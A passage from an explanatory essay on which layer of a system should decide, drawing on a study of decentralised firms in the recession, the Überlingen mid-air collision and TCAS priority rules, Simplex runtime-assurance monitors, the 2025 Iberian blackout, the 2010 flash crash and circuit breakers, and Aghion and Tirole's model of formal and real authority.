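- P is the chance that headquarters can tell from early results what the manager chose. It falls as conditions become more turbulent.
- α is the chance that the manager's preferred choice is also the most profitable.
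- k is the profit lost when it is not.

Suppose α is 0.6, k is 100 and C is 10. If P is 0.7, central control gains 18. If turbulence reduces P to 0.2, central control loses 2, and the firm should leave decisions to the manager. But if the crisis also doubles k to 200, central control gains 6. The theory alone therefore doesn't determine which structure is better in a crisis.

#### How the researchers measured authority

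The first dataset covers medium-sized manufacturers in ten countries, including the United States, Germany and Japan. In 2006, interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without permission, and who in practice decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. The interviewers did not know how the firms were performing, and the managers did not know their answers were being scored. The researchers combined the four answers into one score. They could match 1,330 of the 2,351 firms to data on sales growth.

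The second dataset covers about 8,800 American plants whose headquarters were elsewhere. Managers answered similar questions in 2010, plus two on pay rises and prices. They had to recall who had decided what in 2005, so some answers may be unreliable.

Aghion and colleagues measured the severity of the recession mainly by the change in exports. In the international data, where exports from a firm's industry and country fell, sales dropped by 8.2% a year at firms with above-average decentralisation and by 11.8% at the others, a difference of 3.6 percentage points. Where exports did not fall, the difference was close to zero. In the American data, the more decentralised firms had a nearly identical advantage of 3.5 percentage points.

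In a regression, when an industry's exports fell by 1%, sales fell by 0.062% at a firm with average decentralisation and by 0.020% at one that was a standard deviation more decentralised. Decentralised firms also did better on productivity, where they should have lost ground if central control were better for cutting costs. Profits and market value followed the same pattern in both datasets, but those two results were statistically significant only in the American one.

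#### Whether local knowledge explains the difference

The researchers tested the localist explanation with *product churn*, the number of products a plant had added or dropped since the last census, divided by its average number of products. A plant that made ten products and replaced three would score 0.6. Decentralised plants did better in industries where churn had increased. Accounting for this reduced the link between decentralisation and the fall in exports by a quarter, and the link was no longer significant. Turbulence therefore seems to explain part of the advantage, though other causes may also contribute.

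The benefit came mainly from local authority over products and sales, and much less from local authority over hiring and investment. This fits the localist view, because the recession was largely a fall in demand, and a plant manager in regular contact with business customers could notice changes in what they wanted.

The decentralised firms' advantage remained when the researchers controlled for management quality, size and education, and when they compared plants within the same company. This makes it less likely that better-run firms were just both more decentralised and more resilient. The advantage was absent before the recession and disappeared about five years after the recession began. The researchers also found little sign that a reduced need for coordination explained it. But the firms were not decentralised at random, and the researchers acknowledged that they had no obvious way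 to isolate the effect of decentralisation completely.

They also estimated that differences in decentralisation accounted for an average of 15% of the gap in post-crisis growth between the United States and the other countries. The figure rises to 32% without Sweden, so it is weak evidence because it depends so heavily on which countries are included.

The study compares firms that had placed authority locally before the crisis with firms that had kept it at headquarters. It does not test moving authority once a crisis has begun. Firms seem to move authority slowly, since decentralisation scores changed little from year to year, although the firms that suffered most were more likely to decentralise afterwards.

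The chemical company DuPont had the same difficulty in an earlier depression. In early 1920, a committee of young managers proposed that each product division run its own affairs, but senior managers refused. As losses grew, one executive wanted to appoint a "dictator" with authority over all personnel, while another argued that decentralisation would let the business adapt. DuPont gave its division heads full responsibility in September 1921, after major losses on every product except explosives.

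## Which layer prevails when commands conflict

DuPont's managers argued for more than a year about who should decide, but an airline crew that receives opposite commands from two layers may have half a minute, so it has to know beforehand which one to obey. On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two planes, after one crew followed an air traffic controller and the other followed its onboard collision-avoidance computer.

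### The collision over Überlingen

A Tupolev was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying freight from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Each aircraft also had a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and tells the crew to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. The controller, who could see all the traffic in the region, was the higher layer, and TCAS was the lower one.

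The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from radar data and recordings in both cockpits.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of nearby traffic | TCAS warns of nearby traffic |
| 43 | Controller tells the crew to descend to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | TCAS commands a climb, but the crew keeps descending | TCAS commands a descent, and the crew obeys |
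| 29 | Controller repeats his instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports its descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev had just begun to descend when its TCAS issued a command to climb. The copilot pointed this out, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?" The controller then gave a second instruction, which ended the discussion.

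#### What each layer knew

The controller's radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, and in that time the aircraft came about 4.4 kilometres closer together. He sent the Tupolev down because its flight strip already showed it descending to 35,000 feet further along the route, where Swiss rules called for odd-numbered flight levels. He did not know that TCAS had told the Boeing to descend as well. Twenty seconds before the collision, his screen showed the Boeing only 100 feet lower than before, which was within the normal tolerance. When the next picture came, eight seconds before the collision, he had already turned to another screen to deal with a late Airbus.

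He was also working alone because his colleague had gone to rest. Technicians had disconnected the main telephone lines and the visual collision warning. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger 128 seconds before the collision and tried to call Zurich but could not get through.

TCAS on each aircraft tracked the other's distance, direction and altitude and recalculated the time to their closest approach every second. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so the two systems issued coordinated commands for it to descend and the Tupolev to climb. They received no information about the controller's instructions and sent their commands only to the crews. Equipment for transmitting the commands to the ground automatically was not yet in operation.

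Voice radio was the only remaining channel. The Boeing's copilot was away from his seat when the command came, and the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency. The Boeing's crew reported its descent 23 seconds after the command, but both pilots began speaking at once and the Airbus was calling on another frequency, and the controller did not hear the report.

TCAS could reverse its commands if a crew manoeuvred against them, but only once the aircraft were at least 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two were descending at similar rates and stayed within 100 feet of each other, so TCAS did not reverse its commands. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found in a simulation that a modification designed before the accident would have reversed the commands. The aircraft would then have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had obeyed.

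#### Two workable plans

Either layer's plan could have prevented the collision. For each combination of actions, the table gives an estimate of how far apart the aircraft would have passed. The estimates assume that a crew obeying TCAS reaches the commanded rate of 1,500 feet a minute after eight seconds and holds it.

| | Boeing obeys TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev obeys TCAS and climbs | About 1,400 feet | About 700 feet |
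| Tupolev obeys the controller and descends | Collision | About 1,100 feet |

Eurocontrol's simulation found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The controller's plan would also have worked if the Boeing had stayed where he expected it. The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the other crew followed the controller.

### From unclear guidance to a fixed priority

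The guidance in 2002 was unclear about which command the Tupolev's crew should follow. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) allowed pilots to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. A more technical ICAO document warned against flying opposite to a TCAS command. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow TCAS commands.

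The Tupolev's manual was also inconsistent. It prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS instructions, but it described obeying controllers as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision and listed responses to TCAS as recommendations. The Tupolev's crew had taken a course on the system but had not practised in a simulator, whereas the Boeing's crew had done simulator practice and their training followed clearer American guidance.

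The BFU concluded that contradictory rules had contributed to the accident, along with the controller's late instruction, the Tupolev's continued descent and poor staffing in Zurich. Russia disagreed about the crew's choice, arguing in a statement published with the appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, that the crew could not climb because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above. But when TCAS first told the crew to climb, the Tupolev was still close to 36,000 feet and the controller had not yet given the other aircraft's altitude, so Russia's argument explains only why climbing would have seemed dangerous later.

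In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS commands, officially called "resolution advisories", whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after the command. That is now the rule. In their guidance, IATA, the airlines' trade association, and Eurocontrol tell crews to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction and to notify the controller immediately. The Swiss aviation office's notice *Resolution advisories* (BAZL, 2025) sets out the same duty.

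#### How often crews comply

*What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace to measure compliance. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and included 1,373 commands, about one every 6,600 hours. The table shows how crews responded to the first command in an encounter.

| Response | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
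|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 16% |
| In the opposite direction | 34% | 18% |
| Stronger than required | 4% | 11% |

The second column covers only commands that lasted at least 12 seconds, so part of the improvement may come from looking at different cases. The radar data could also be up to three seconds late, and the altitudes and climb rates were partly estimates.

The 34% figure includes crews that were told to level off, so it does not mean that a third of crews flew towards another aircraft. About two-thirds of commands told a crew to level off, often as its aircraft approached an altitude that the controller had already kept clear. Around 40% of those crews were still increasing their rate of climb or descent after eight seconds. When TCAS commanded a climb or descent, crews went the opposite way in 6% to 20% of cases, but only 20% to 25% had responded correctly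 after eight seconds.

Drozdowski and Michalski could not determine how much these errors reduced safety. They also did not report how often a controller had given a contrary instruction, so their results do not show how many pilots would repeat the Tupolev crew's choice.

The corrected edition of *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) added a second method of judging pilots' responses and still found that crews often responded incorrectly. It also found that aircraft were operating daily with TCAS out of service or set to give only warnings. IATA planned to add measures based on the second method to its flight-data service in 2025, letting participating airlines monitor their own crews.

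### Why the lower layer has priority

By the time TCAS gives a command, the higher layer has little time to use its wider view. At Überlingen, the controller might have had to wait up to 12 seconds for a new radar picture, and his first instruction took nearly 8 seconds to say. If the crew then needed 5 seconds to respond, 25 of the 36 seconds between the command and the collision would have passed. The controller might have had time to give one instruction, but not to see its effect and correct it.

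The information that mattered was also local. At that point, each crew needed to know the other aircraft's distance, altitude and rate of climb or descent, not the traffic over the rest of Switzerland. TCAS had newer figures for all three than the controller did. The pilots could not get these figures by looking out of the window, because at night they could see the other aircraft's lights but could not judge its altitude or path.

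The third reason is that TCAS coordinates the two aircraft. A trivial 50-foot difference determined which one should climb, and the opposite choice might have worked just as well, but the crews had to move in different directions. A crew that overrides its own command also makes the other crew's command unsafe.

A rule that the controller always prevails would have prevented this collision if the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS and stayed level. But it would give crews no protection when the controller is silent, late or mistaken, which are the failures TCAS is meant to catch. TCAS sometimes issues commands, especially to level off, when the controller has separated the aircraft correctly, but obeying them usually does little harm.

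#### When another order is better

The controller should prevail while there is still time to use their wider view. At high altitude, TCAS gives its first warning up to 48 seconds before the closest approach, and pilots may not manoeuvre on that warning alone. Once the danger has passed, they return to the controller's last clearance. TCAS therefore has priority only briefly, and control returns to the controller automatically.

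TCAS also has lower priority near the ground. It stops commanding faster descents below 1,450 feet and gives no climb or descent commands below roughly 1,000 feet. If it conflicts with the separate terrain warning system, the crew obeys the terrain warning, because a manoeuvre that avoids another aircraft could still fly the plane into the ground.

TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, the device that replies to its radio signals. A controller who sees such an aircraft on radar, or a pilot who sees it directly, has information that TCAS lacks. The problem is worse in the invented bank's decision about stopping all payments through one large service. The account comparison takes two minutes but lacks the human team's knowledge of whether the payments are genuine. Giving it priority over the team would speed up the decision without supplying that knowledge.

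### Letting a simple controller take over

TCAS depends on a crew to carry out its commands. With *runtime assurance*, the machine itself switches from one controller to another when it approaches a safety limit. The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers first proposed for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains, it has three parts:

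- a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network and has no guarantee of safety;
- a simple safe controller, which engineers can check thoroughly;
- a monitor, which decides which of the two controls the machine.

The safe controller doesn't have to finish the task. A delivery robot's safe controller may only be able to brake, while its high-performance controller navigates a building. Because the monitor passes on only one controller's commands, the machine can't carry out half of each plan, which is what the two aircraft did.

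#### Switching early enough

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. If it waits until the machine reaches the limit, even a perfect safe controller may be too late.

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system in F-16 fighters, in service since 2014, works on this principle, although the controller it overrides is usually a human pilot. It continually predicts the path of an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If that path comes too close to the ground, the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up by itself. In a simplified version, the height an aircraft loses before it levels out is

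height lost = v × sin γ × τ + (v²/a) × (1 − cos γ)

- v is the speed and γ is the angle of the dive.
- τ is the delay before the pull-up begins, including the time needed to roll upright.
- a is the acceleration that bends the path upwards, after subtracting gravity.

The first term is the height lost during the delay, and the second is the height lost while pulling up. Suppose the aircraft is flying at 250 metres a second, the delay is 2 seconds, and the pull-up acceleration is four times gravity.

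| Angle of dive | Lost during the delay | Lost while pulling up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 87 m | 24 m | 111 m |
| 30° | 250 m | 213 m | 463 m |
| 60° | 433 m | 796 m | 1,229 m |

The monitor must start the recovery before the aircraft's height above the terrain falls to this total, with some margin for errors. At 30°, each extra second of delay adds 250 × sin 30° = 125 metres. A fixed limit of 1,229 metres would be high enough for all three dives, but it would interrupt a lot of deliberate low flying, and pilots might then switch the system off. Calculating the limit from the current dive lets the system wait until a recovery is necessary.

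In 2016 an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness during a training flight over Arizona, and the aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of a dive. The US Air Force credits the system with saving several other pilots. The Arizona case is good evidence that the recovery works, since an unconscious pilot could not have flown it, but these cases do not show how often the system intervenes unnecessarily.

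#### Supervising a learned controller

A learned controller's next action is harder for the monitor to predict than a dive. One solution is *reachability analysis*, which calculates every position the machine could reach within a given time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes its use with a learned navigation system whose proposed movements take effect only while the monitor permits them.

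The switching condition has to allow for the worst thing the learned controller could do before the next check. Consider an invented warehouse robot that moves at speed v, can accelerate at rate a and brakes at rate b. If the monitor checks it every Δ seconds, the robot needs a clear distance ahead of at least

distance = vΔ + aΔ²/2 + (v + aΔ)²/(2b)

The first two terms cover the distance the robot travels if it accelerates until the next check, and the last covers braking from its new speed. A robot moving at 2 metres per second, which can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and brake at 2, needs 1.31 metres to stop if the monitor checks every tenth of a second and 2.69 metres if it checks every half second. A slower monitor therefore has to take control from the learned controller much earlier.

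This calculation does not depend on how well the developers trained the learned controller, but it does require the monitor to have accurate values for the robot's speed, its distance from obstacles and the strength of its brakes. If a wet floor halves the braking, the robot needs 2.41 metres, and a monitor that still allows only 1.31 metres will switch too late. The monitor also checks only for collisions, so it won't stop the robot from delivering the wrong box.

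The monitor must also decide when to give control back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a module that returns control once the system is safe and stable again. If the warehouse robot's monitor returned control at exactly 1.31 metres, control could switch back and forth repeatedly as the robot neared a shelf. Requiring 2 metres of clear floor before the learned controller resumes would prevent much of this.

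### When a fast veto is safe

A fast layer can safely stop a slower layer's action only if there is a safe alternative. Refusing a card payment is usually safe because the customer can try another card. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so TCAS needs a prepared manoeuvre as well as the power to override. Braking is safe for the robot on an empty warehouse floor, but it may not be on a railway crossing. Even a stop that is safe for one machine can do damage if many machines stop at once.

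The fast layer must also be able to observe the danger directly. TCAS can measure how quickly another aircraft is approaching, and the robot can measure the distance to a shelf. If the trigger depends on facts that only the higher layer has, the fast layer will either stop too often or miss real dangers.

Every layer, including the people who carry out the commands, has to know the order of priority. The Tupolev's manual clearly ranked terrain warnings above TCAS, but it did not rank TCAS above the controller as clearly. Both crews also needed to follow the same order of priority, because each aircraft's safety depended on what the other did.

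Finally, the higher layer must learn of the veto at once, or it may keep giving instructions based on a plan that no longer applies. In 2002, ICAO's rules already barred controllers from trying to change an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported a TCAS command. The Zurich controller could not apply that rule because he did not hear the report. By the time of Drozdowski and Michalski's study, transponders were sending details of TCAS commands to ground radar within three seconds. A message that fast would have reached him at least 33 seconds before the collision, four seconds before he told the Tupolev to descend a second time.

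## When fast local decisions harm the whole

TCAS works partly because the two aircraft coordinate their commands. Many fast protective devices don't coordinate and respond only to their own measurements. Each may respond correctly to what it measures and still worsen conditions for the next, which then acts too. In a tightly coupled system, this cascade can finish before the layer with broader information can respond.

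### A cascade of five power plants

Suppose five solar plants help hold down the voltage of a grid. High voltage can damage equipment, so each plant disconnects once the voltage has been at or above its limit for two seconds. Every disconnection raises the voltage for the remaining plants by 3 kilovolts (kV). The voltage is 430 kV when a disturbance adds 2 kV.

| Plant | Limit | Voltage when it disconnects | Voltage afterwards |
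|---|---|---|---|
| A | 432 kV | 432 kV | 435 kV |
| B | 434 kV | 435 kV | 438 kV |
| C | 437 kV | 438 kV | 441 kV |
| D | 440 kV | 441 kV | 444 kV |
| E | 443 kV | 444 kV | 447 kV |

The disturbance reached only A's limit, yet all five plants are gone within ten seconds. After i plants have disconnected, the next one follows if

V + r × i ≥ L

where V is the voltage just after the disturbance, r is the rise that each disconnection causes, and L is the next plant's limit. If r were 1 kV, the voltage would reach only 433 kV after A left, and B would stay connected. If the disturbance had added 1 kV instead of 2, no plant would have disconnected at all.

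Each plant disconnected at its limit, so someone examining any single plant would find no fault. An operator watching the whole grid could see the problem, but if lowering the voltage took two minutes, it would be done 110 seconds after the last plant had disconnected.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people were affected, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, appointed 49 experts to investigate. Its media briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), calls this the first European blackout caused by overvoltage.

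Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage by producing it. Many Spanish power plants were absorbing reactive power that day, so losing them raised the voltage, as in the example.

In the half hour before the collapse, power flows across the grid had twice begun to swing back and forth. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but these steps also raised the voltage. The voltage was below 420 kV at 12:32:00.

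| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and smaller wind and solar units lose another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
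| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the system collapses |

Only 22 seconds passed between the Granada disconnection and the loss of synchronism, after which the grid was beyond saving.

#### The local protection settings

The Granada transformer disconnected although the main grid was within its normal voltage range. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives the voltage on the transformer's 400 kV side as 417.9 kV. The protective device was responding to overvoltage on the 220 kV side, where the wind and solar plants connected. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, suggests that voltage on the main grid was probably changing too quickly for the transformer's regulator to keep up. Some rises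 exceeded 15 kV in 30 seconds.

Spain also left little room between normal operation and disconnection. It allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The margin was therefore between zero and 5 kV. It would have been 15 to 20 kV with the 420 kV limit common elsewhere in Europe.

Some plants disconnected below the voltage that the rules required them to withstand, and others disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. The blackout was therefore only partly a case of correct local decisions adding up to harm. The panel could not explain every disconnection because, as pv magazine reported, several plant owners had no fault records to provide.

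#### Which controls were automatic

*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) distinguishes manual from automatic voltage control. EPRI adds details about Spain.

| Equipment | How it controlled voltage |
|---|---|
| Shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power | Operators connected and disconnected nearly all of them by hand |
| Transmission lines | Operators switched them by hand |
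| Transformers | Some adjusted automatically and others by hand |
| Nuclear, hydroelectric, coal and gas plants | Automatically, but several provided less than the rules required |
| Wind and solar plants | They did not respond to voltage |
| Converter stations and one other electronic device | Automatically, but they were in the north |

Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units while generating 100 MW might absorb only 10 at 50 MW, even if the voltage was rising. When large plants reduced their output after 12:32:00, they therefore absorbed less reactive power and held the voltage down less. Central and southern Spain then depended on conventional plants for any fast response, and EPRI found that fewer of these were scheduled to control voltage that day than on any earlier day of 2025.

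#### What the operators could see and do

Operators had about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity connected at 12:32. They had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the swings pulled the voltage down, and they had no time to reconnect it. They also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power that plants should have absorbed and what they did absorb. They could see little of what rooftop solar systems were doing. Data from two manufacturers indicated that many of these systems were switching off as the voltage rose.

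Operators made more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning, according to EPRI's count. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and changed the voltage settings of the direct-current link twice. Programs that check whether a grid is still safe after such changes typically run every 5 to 15 minutes. The public reports don't list the programs the Spanish control room had, but the final 84 seconds would have fitted between two runs of any program on that schedule.

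The higher layer had some of the relevant information in time to use it. In recordings that EPRI reviewed, operators discussed a shortage of plants able to control voltage in the south. They cited the market's merit order, which ranks plants by price, as an obstacle to getting more. It is unclear from the recordings whether the operators thought they had the authority to override that order. An instruction to start another plant would have had to come well before 12:32, so any doubt about who could give it mattered more than the operators' reaction time.

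EPRI did this work for Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants in Spain, and Endesa supplied the recordings. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), also had an interest in the dispute, and maintained that its reactors had worked correctly and could not replace the fast control that power plants were supposed to provide. The expert panel found fault with both the plants' performance and the manual reactors.

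#### Why the emergency plan failed

The automatic emergency plan responded correctly to falling frequency by disconnecting customers, as designed. This helps when a grid has too little generation, because it lowers demand to match supply. But the grid also had an overvoltage, and customers' equipment helps hold the voltage down, so disconnecting them can raise it further. EPRI thinks this may have made the overvoltage worse.

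UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that the grid would have lost synchronism even with much higher *inertia*, the resistance of spinning generators to changes in speed. The panel's simulations indicated that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

The panel made 22 voluntary recommendations. It said grid operators should switch shunt reactors automatically and monitor reactive power reserves in real time. Renewable plants should respond to voltage wherever possible, and Spain should keep its main grid between 380 and 420 kV. The panel also wants checks on the settings that disconnect plants, and emergency plans that can handle rapid changes in voltage. Spain had already changed one of the rules in June 2025 to let renewable plants help control voltage, according to an industry statement carried by Strategic Energy.

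### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A similar cascade can happen in a market, among trading programs instead of power plants. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 before rebounding. The staffs of the two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published their findings that September, and *Flash Crash report released* (2010) quotes the executive summary.

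At 2:32 pm an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) recalls in his statement *Crash Cart* that sellers were already having trouble finding buyers. The firm's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

The rule treats a busy market as one that can absorb more sales. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute and the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts among themselves until volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, even though no new buyer has arrived.

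On May 6, 2010, high-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, bought some of the firm's contracts and then resold them, largely to one another. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45 pm, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the regulators' conclusion that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb large orders.

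The contract's price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 pm an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover.

The timing suggests that the pause helped. The firm's program kept selling until about 2:51 pm, so the recovery did not depend on the largest seller stopping. But this was a single event with nothing to compare it to, and buyers might have returned after a 5% fall without a pause. The regulators' account is also incomplete. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with orders he intended to cancel, and the CFTC alleged that he had contributed to that day's imbalance.

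The pause did not cover individual shares. Many firms' share-trading programs had stopped separately when they detected extreme price movements, to protect the firms from errors and losses. Once enough firms had withdrawn, some orders could be filled only at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, such as one cent or $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. A firm that stops alone removes a buyer while others are still selling, whereas a pause for everyone stops buying and selling together.

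### How circuit breakers buy time

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically halts all trading when prices move by a set amount. Suppose heavy selling pushes prices down by 1% a minute, and investors need ten minutes to find out whether any bad news justifies it. Without a halt, prices fall another 10% while investors investigate. With a 15-minute halt, prices stay where they are, and investors have five minutes left after investigating to place orders.

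A trading halt has to last long enough for the layer with the necessary information to respond. Trading programs can send new orders within five seconds, but people can do almost nothing in that time. Anyone supervising a group of fast AI agents faces the same problem.

The 2010 crash was too small to trigger the market-wide halt, which then required a fall of at least 10%. Regulators later lowered the first threshold to a 7% fall in the S&P 500, which halts trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall triggers a second halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Falls past the first threshold halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread.

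#### When a halt speeds up selling

An approaching halt gives investors a reason to trade sooner. If trading halts when the market is down 7%, someone who plans to sell in the afternoon may sell at once when it is down 6%, while they still can. If many people do this, their sales cause the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On both days when prices reached the first threshold, they fell to the second within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. The narrow gap between the thresholds probably worsened the falls, because investors who returned from the first halt knew that another 2% drop would prevent them from selling until the next day. But Chinese shares were already under pressure,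 so the rule can't account for the whole fall.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a rule that halts trading when share prices fall to a threshold. In the model, the rule tends to lower prices and make them more volatile even before a halt. The added volatility makes a halt more likely, and the likelihood rises further as prices near the threshold.

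The evidence from the American trading halts of March 2020 is more favourable. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. However, the exchanges were assessing their own rule, and nobody knows how those four days would have gone without it. The different results in China and the United States suggest that the size of the thresholds and the gap between them matter a great deal.

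Halting securities one at a time can keep information from spreading between them, even though halts are meant to give information time to arrive. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 halts on 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, but they can't do that when one of the two has stopped trading.

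### Choosing a remedy

The table compares remedies for the five-plant example by the number of plants that disconnect after a 2 kV disturbance and after a 4 kV disturbance. The reactor lowers the voltage by 4 kV, and its controller triggers it when the voltage reaches 434 kV.

| Change to the grid | 2 kV disturbance | 4 kV disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| A's limit raised to 434 kV | 0 | 5 |
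| Normal voltage kept 1 kV lower | 0 | 5 |
| Reactor that switches automatically after 1 second | 1 | 0 |
| The same reactor, switched by hand after 2 minutes | 5 | 5 |
| Each disconnection adds 1 kV instead of 3 | 1 | 2 |

Better settings and a lower normal voltage prevent the smaller cascade, but they do not stop a cascade once it starts. The automatic reactor deals with the larger disturbance before any plant has waited two seconds. In the smaller disturbance, the voltage reaches the reactor's trigger only after A has disconnected. Setting the trigger at 432 kV would keep A connected too, so the settings of the reactor and the plants have to be chosen together.

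Weakening the links between plants is the only change in the table that limits the damage without preventing the first disconnection or responding to it. On a real grid, this could mean installing equipment throughout the network to absorb reactive power, so that losing one plant doesn't change its neighbours' voltage much. This kind of slack is expensive because the equipment would be idle much of the time.

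Automatic switching has worked on real grids. EPRI reports that the French operator uses it for about half of its comparable equipment. In Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession in response to a seven-second fault, which helped prevent a collapse. These devices also act on local measurements, so bad settings could make them switch back and forth or overcorrect the voltage. Designers therefore have to consider the whole grid when they choose the settings.

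Faster shared signals help only if a layer can act on them in time. A live display of missing reactive power might have led Spanish operators to call for another plant during the morning. At 12:33:16 it would have been too late for a person to act on the display, but an automatic controller could still have used the signal.

A grid can't use a pause like the one in Chicago, because supply and demand must match continuously and halting everything would be a blackout. EPRI notes that disconnecting customers or power plants tends to worsen an overvoltage. Operators could instead cut off the affected area to save the rest, but EPRI considers this very risky and hard to design. Disconnecting the lines to France kept the collapse from spreading across Europe, but it also removed the last outside support for Spain and Portugal.

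Restarting is also much harder on a grid. The futures market reopened after five seconds, while Spain's transmission system did not fully recover until about 4 a.m. the next day. Several attempts to restart individual regions failed, and operators had to re-energise them from neighbouring areas. The German banks' halt to direct debits in August 2025 was closer to the futures market pause, since the banks could still process genuine payments later.

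## When the layers have different interests

The trading firms that withdrew from the market on 6 May 2010 protected themselves at the expense of other sellers. The models of Radner and Van Zandt leave out such conflicts of interest. When interests differ, the higher layer's information may be biased as well as late, because lower layers supply much of it and may report whatever leads to the decision they prefer.

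### Formal and real authority

*Formal authority* is the recognised right to decide. *Real authority* is effective control over the decision, which often lies with whoever holds the information. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, give the example of shareholders, who have limited control over their board of directors. Top executives may dominate the board, but they often approve whatever the divisions propose.

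In their model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look identical at first, and some are so bad that nobody would choose one blindly. The superior studies the projects and learns everything about them with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate also studies them, and learns everything with probability e. The superior's favourite project earns her B, and the subordinate's favourite gives him a private benefit b, such as useful experience. Their interests partly overlap, so his favourite earns her αB on average and hers gives him βb, where α and β are at most 1.

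If the superior has formal authority, the expected payoffs are

superior = EB + (1 − E)eαB − cost of studying

subordinate = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − cost of studying

When she is informed, she chooses her own favourite. When only he is informed, she approves his proposal, because αB is better than nothing. He then has real authority without formal authority.

If she delegates formal authority to him, the payoffs become

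superior = eαB + (1 − e)EB − cost of studying

subordinate = eb + (1 − e)Eβb − cost of studying

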